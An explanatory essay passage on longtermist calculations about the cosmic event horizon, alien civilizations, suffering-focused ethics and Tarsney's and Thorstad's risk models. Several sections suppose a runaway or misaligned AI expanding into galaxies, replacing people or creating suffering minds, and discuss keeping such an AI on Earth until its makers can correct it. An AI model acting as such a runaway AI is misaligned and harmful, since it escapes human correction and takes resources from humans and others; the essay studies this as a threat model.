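In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the accelerationism he sees in the paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. One reader objected that the same formula would justify killing 97% of humanity if the other 3% could then expect to live for 1,400 years, a trade most people would reject. Bostrom leaves future generations out of the analysis, and he had already said in 2003 that people who count only the living would have to balance speed against safety. The two papers reach different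 conclusions about timing because they count different people, and the horizon has little influence on either conclusion.

### What if there is no horizon?

The evidence that dark energy is weakening is not strong enough to count as a discovery. But if twice as many galaxies are always worth twice as much, even a small chance that dark energy will fade away can dominate an estimate of the future's value.

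Suppose, as an illustration, that there is a 99% chance that dark energy stays constant and a 1% chance that it fades in the way that the formula fitted to the 2025 DESI data implies. In the second case, the reachable volume keeps growing, so the result depends on how late a galaxy is still worth reaching:

| Latest useful arrival | Volume within reach if dark energy fades, compared with ΛCDM | Share of the expected total that comes from the 1% chance |
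|---|---|---|
| 100 billion years | 9 times | 8% |
| 1 trillion years | 440 times | 82% |
| 100 trillion years, when the last stars die | about 140,000 times | 99.9% |
| No limit | infinite | all of it |

The 1% chance raises the expected number of galaxies from 20 billion to about 108 billion if the cut-off is a trillion years. Without a cut-off, any chance above zero makes the expected number infinite.

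If there is no horizon, patience is even more attractive, because the galaxies stay within reach and a delay loses far less. With the trillion-year cut-off, lowering the risk by one percentage point would justify waiting about 190 million years, if no other danger threatened in the meantime.

One reply is that value has an upper limit. Suppose that 20 billion galaxies already provide 90% of the greatest possible value. A 1% chance of unlimited galaxies then raises the expected value by only about a tenth of 1%. Bostrom anticipated this kind of reply in 2003. He accepted that some goods, such as diversity, might add less and less value as a population grows, but argued that the conclusion would be similar if a significant part of what matters kept growing with the population. Olson offers a reason to think that colonies could matter to us even if they were too far away to send a message home.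 People want to leave a better world to their great-great-grandchildren, who will never support them in old age, and they could care about distant colonies in the same way.

The possibility of other civilizations is another reason to doubt the huge totals. Ord notes that in a large enough universe without travel limits, an expanding civilization would eventually meet others on every side, as long as the chance of one arising is not exactly zero. If one arises for every 100 billion galaxies, for example, each civilization's share can't average more than 100 billion galaxies. A 1% chance of no horizon would then raise the expected total by about 4% instead of more than 400%.

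In mathematics, infinitely many parties can each get an infinite share of an infinite supply, just as a full hotel with infinitely many rooms can fit new guests by moving the existing ones to other rooms. But the parties would need to agree on a starting point for dividing up space. Ord doubts that they could do this in a universe that has no centre and where no message can travel faster than light.

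Ord also points out that most matter may eventually decay. A traveller who arrived late enough would find only a few electrons, positrons and faint photons, and collecting them might take more energy than they could provide. This reply has limited force because decay would make the total finite but not small. In a universe dominated by matter, the reachable volume eventually grows in proportion to time. If matter lasted for 10³³ years, travellers could reach roughly 10²⁴ times the volume of the affectable universe, and even a tiny chance of that would still dominate the calculation. A limit on value or a universe with neighbours would limit the total more.

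### Who would use the galaxies otherwise?

How much is lost when an AI takes a galaxy depends on what would otherwise have happened there. As an illustration, let a galaxy settled by humanity's descendants be worth 1 and an empty one 0. Suppose that a runaway AI would also create nothing of value, that other civilizations would do as well with a galaxy as humans would, and that the AI would get there before them. The average losses per galaxy are then:

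| Share of galaxies that others would eventually claim | Loss if humans die out and nothing expands from Earth | Loss if a runaway AI expands | Benefit of keeping that AI on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Human extinction and a runaway AI are equally bad for the distant future if the universe has no other civilizations. If it has many, extinction is much less bad, because they would settle the galaxies that humans would have, whereas a runaway AI would take those galaxies from them too.

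*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, a 2025 essay, develops this argument from two hypotheses. The "civ-saturation" hypothesis is that space-faring civilizations will claim most resources whether or not humanity becomes one of them. The "civ-similarity" hypothesis is that a human civilization would produce about as much value from each unit of resources as the others would. If both are true, people who care most about the long term should worry less about nuclear war and pandemics, though these would still be terrible for people alive at the time. They should instead try to ensure that whatever expands from Earth has good values.

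In a hypothetical set of 100 equally likely futures, humanity expands and does well in 40, a runaway AI expands in 20, and nothing leaves Earth in the other 40. One policy prevents extinction in 12 of the futures where nothing leaves Earth. Those 12 then split in the same two-to-one ratio, adding eight good expansions and four runaway AIs. Another policy keeps half of the original 20 runaway AIs on Earth.

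If nobody else would claim the galaxies, the first policy raises the number of futures in which they are put to good use from 40 to 48, and the second leaves it at 40. If others would claim all of them and use them well, the number starts at 80. The first policy lowers it to 76, because four more runaway AIs escape, while the second raises it to 90. The essay therefore suggests a backup plan for AI safety, such as giving early AI systems a preference against colonizing space. Their makers could remove this preference once they knew they could correct the system.

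The argument depends partly on decision theory. In a very large universe there may be exact copies of any person, and under evidential decision theory, a person's choice is evidence about what their copies will choose. Worlds with many civilizations are likely to contain more copies, so a decision-maker who cares about the combined effect of all the copies' choices should give those worlds more weight. Someone who counts only the effects of a single choice has less reason to do so.

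Critics dispute both hypotheses. The essay quotes a comment in which Ord says that humanity is probably alone in the affectable universe. If the chance of being alone is 85%, the figure given by one way of reasoning about our existence, extinction would still destroy at least 85% of the value at stake, even if aliens would claim every galaxy in the remaining cases. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue that people's considered values probably depend on human biology and culture, so a human future is likely to suit those values better than an alien one. The essay accepts that the similarity hypothesis could be false for this reason, especially if alien values vary widely.

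Others are less sure that humans would do better. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni notes that humans are the only known species that might colonize space. Their record includes widening moral concern, but also genocide and factory farming.

Replacements could also come from Earth. In another comment the essay quotes, the philosopher William MacAskill says one could reasonably assign a 90% chance that another technological species would evolve after human extinction, and a 90% chance that aliens would settle the star systems humans would have settled. If these chances were independent, there would be only a 1% chance that the galaxies went unclaimed. The horizon would barely limit a second species on Earth, since one that appeared 100 million years from now could still reach about 98% of the galaxies. But a runaway AI that had taken the planet apart would prevent such a species from evolving,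 whereas a pandemic might not.

### If preventing suffering comes first

The estimates so far assume that an empty galaxy is worth no more than an inhabited one. People who give priority to preventing suffering may disagree. For example, if a settled galaxy contained a thousand happy lives for every life of extreme suffering, anyone who thought that the one terrible life outweighed the thousand good ones would prefer the galaxy to stay empty.

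On this view, what a runaway AI would do matters a great deal. An AI that turned galaxies into paperclips without creating any minds might be no worse than empty space, and better than a human expansion that included a lot of suffering. But an AI that created suffering minds, as part of its goal or as a by-product of its computing, would be far worse than extinction. MacAskill similarly distinguishes a misaligned AI that promotes suffering from one that promotes something worthless.

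A crowded universe may not be reassuring either. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes the writer Brian Tomasik, who thinks humans may be more compassionate than a typical alien species. But he adds that human-inspired computers might contain more of what we would recognize as suffering, and that competition between civilizations could be dangerous. DiGiovanni concludes that, given this uncertainty, it may be better to improve the lives that will exist than to try to raise or lower the chance of extinction.

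The horizon is good news for anyone who prioritizes reducing suffering, because it limits the harm that anything from Earth could do. So a small chance that there is no horizon makes the worst case much worse.

### Should such large totals guide decisions?

Longtermism is the view that what people should do now depends mainly on how their actions could affect the far future. But these effects are hard to predict, and later events may undo them. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* uses a model to test whether the size of the future makes up for these problems.

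The model compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is on public health, where it would save about 333 lives, or about 10,000 years of healthy life. Tarsney makes this the unit of value. The other is on reducing the risk of human extinction in the next thousand years, and its expected value is

$$EV=p\int_0^{t_f}\bigl(v_e+v_s\,n(st)\bigr)\,e^{-rt}\,dt$$

Here p is the increase in the chance of survival that the money buys. The integral starts a thousand years from now, when settlement of other stars begins, and ends at t_f, when the last stars burn out. v_e is the yearly value of civilization on Earth, v_s is the value each settled star adds, and n(st) is the number of stars settlers can reach by travelling at speed s for a time t.

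The last factor, e^(−rt), reduces the expected effect of the money over time. Tarsney calls r the rate of "exogenous nullifying events", and the factor is the chance that none has happened by time t. After such an event, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years. For example, the survivors might die out later, or aliens might have claimed the galaxies if humanity had not survived.

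Tarsney deliberately chooses cautious inputs. He assumes that if everyone on Earth worked on nothing else for a thousand years, the chance of survival would rise by only one percentage point. Since $1 million buys about 20,000 of the 10¹⁶ working hours in that time, p is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star supports 300 million people. The results are:

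| Average time between nullifying events | Value compared with public health | Time by which 99% of the value has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 10,000 years |
| 7,400 years | 1 | 74,000 years |
| 100,000 years | 33,000 | 1 million years |
| 1 million years | 47 million | 5.6 million years |
| 100 million years | 450 billion | 1 billion years |

The model leaves out cosmic expansion, and the last column shows why this seldom affects the result. If a nullifying event happens every 100,000 years on average, almost all the value arrives within a million years, when settlers have travelled only 100,000 light-years and are still inside the Milky Way. The event horizon and the other 20 billion galaxies then make no difference. Expansion matters only if civilization is extraordinarily stable. If the average wait is 10 billion years, settlers in the model are 10 billion light-years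 away by the time 99% of the value has arrived, about six times as far as they could get at that speed in an expanding universe.

The case for reducing extinction risk becomes much stronger when Tarsney allows for uncertainty about the inputs. A one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles other stars, combined with a one-in-a-thousand chance that nullifying events are at least a million years apart, is enough to make the $1 million worth about 47 times as much as it would be if spent on public health. Adding a one-in-a-million chance that each star could support 10²⁵ simulated people raises this to more than 100 billion times. He concludes that longtermism survives the challenge for anyone willing to maximize expected value, but possibly only because of tiny chances of enormously valuable outcomes. Many people distrust this kind of reasoning, which philosophers call fanaticism. A universe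 with no horizon raises the same problem, since small probabilities are then multiplied by even larger values.

### Does high risk make the future less valuable?

Thorstad thinks that many longtermist estimates are too high even before anyone objects to small probabilities. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts with a simple model in which every century of human existence has the same value v, and humanity has the same chance r of dying out in each one. The expected value of the future is then

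$$V=v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i=\frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

If the risk is 20% a century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one. Halving the risk for this century alone adds half a century's worth of value, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. In this model, great danger makes a long future unlikely, though people who think humanity is in great danger often take that as a reason to value its survival more.

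Growth in the value of future centuries makes reducing risk more valuable, but far less so if the risk stays high. Suppose the value of each century grows as the square of the number of centuries passed, roughly as it might if people were spreading across a surface. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 50,000 times the value of the present century if the risk is 0.2% a century, but only 4.5 times if it is 20%.

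The same reasoning makes the affectable universe look hard to fill. Even light would take about 30 billion years, or 300 million centuries, to reach half of its galaxies. To have a 1% chance of lasting that long, a civilization would need an average extinction risk of no more than about one in 65 million per century. This illustrative figure assumes that a single disaster could end the civilization, which becomes less likely once its settlements are far apart.

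Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, finds a similar problem in a well-known estimate for biosecurity. The original study considered a $250 billion programme to reduce the risk of a human-ending biological disaster by 1%. Its most favourable model put the cost at 13 cents to $5 per year of life saved. When Thorstad adds a total extinction risk of 20% a century from all causes, the cost rises to $50 to $200. If the programme reduces the risk only in the present century, the cost is $250 to $1,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. He also says that estimates often assume a large future population, although the population might shrink.

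Thorstad identifies one good way to avoid his conclusion, which is that humanity may be living through a short "time of perils", after which the risk falls to a very low level. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and then drops to 0.01% a century, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 160 centuries. If the 20% risk lasts for 50 centuries, the same reduction is worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity would probably not survive to reach the safer period.

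He doubts that growing wisdom or wealth would reduce the risk that much. But he sets aside the most relevant argument here, that advanced AI could do it. A superintelligence might protect people from most other dangers if it shared human goals, or replace people if it did not. If so, the risk from AI would be concentrated in a single transition, and getting through it safely could be worth far more than the simple model suggests.

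*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that Thorstad's conclusion requires near certainty that the risk will never fall almost to zero. For example, a 1% chance that the risk drops to one in a million per century after a two-century time of perils would make the same reduction worth about 160 centuries. This is a good reply to anyone who accepts expected value reasoning. It is less convincing to someone who objects to letting unlikely outcomes dominate a decision, though 1% is far larger than the probabilities that worry Tarsney.

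### Finite effects in an infinite universe

Ord notes that the universe may be infinite, with much the same pattern of galaxies everywhere. In that case, the affectable universe is a vanishingly small share of the whole. If infinitely many worthwhile lives also exist elsewhere, the total is infinite with or without the affectable universe's 20 billion galaxies.

Taken literally, this would make every action pointless, including saving a child from drowning. A better method is to compare two futures place by place and add up only the differences. Let the value at place i be x_i if humanity survives and y_i if a runaway AI takes over. The difference between the futures is

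$$\Delta V=\sum_i(x_i-y_i)$$

Places that nothing from Earth can affect add zero to the sum, because x_i and y_i are the same there. If there is an event horizon, Earth can affect only a finite region, so the sum is finite as long as the value in each galaxy is. This makes it easier to compare outcomes in an infinite universe. Without a horizon, the differences could spread to infinitely many galaxies, and the sum might be infinite or have no definite value.

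In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad doubts that humans can create infinite value, because our future light cone contains a finite amount of space. He also warns against relying on any particular theory of infinite value, since philosophers have not agreed on one.

The problem returns under evidential decision theory. An infinite universe could contain infinitely many copies of the same decision-maker, most of them far beyond one another's horizons. If a choice on Earth counts as evidence about what all the copies choose, the sum again has infinitely many terms, even though no signal could travel between most of them.
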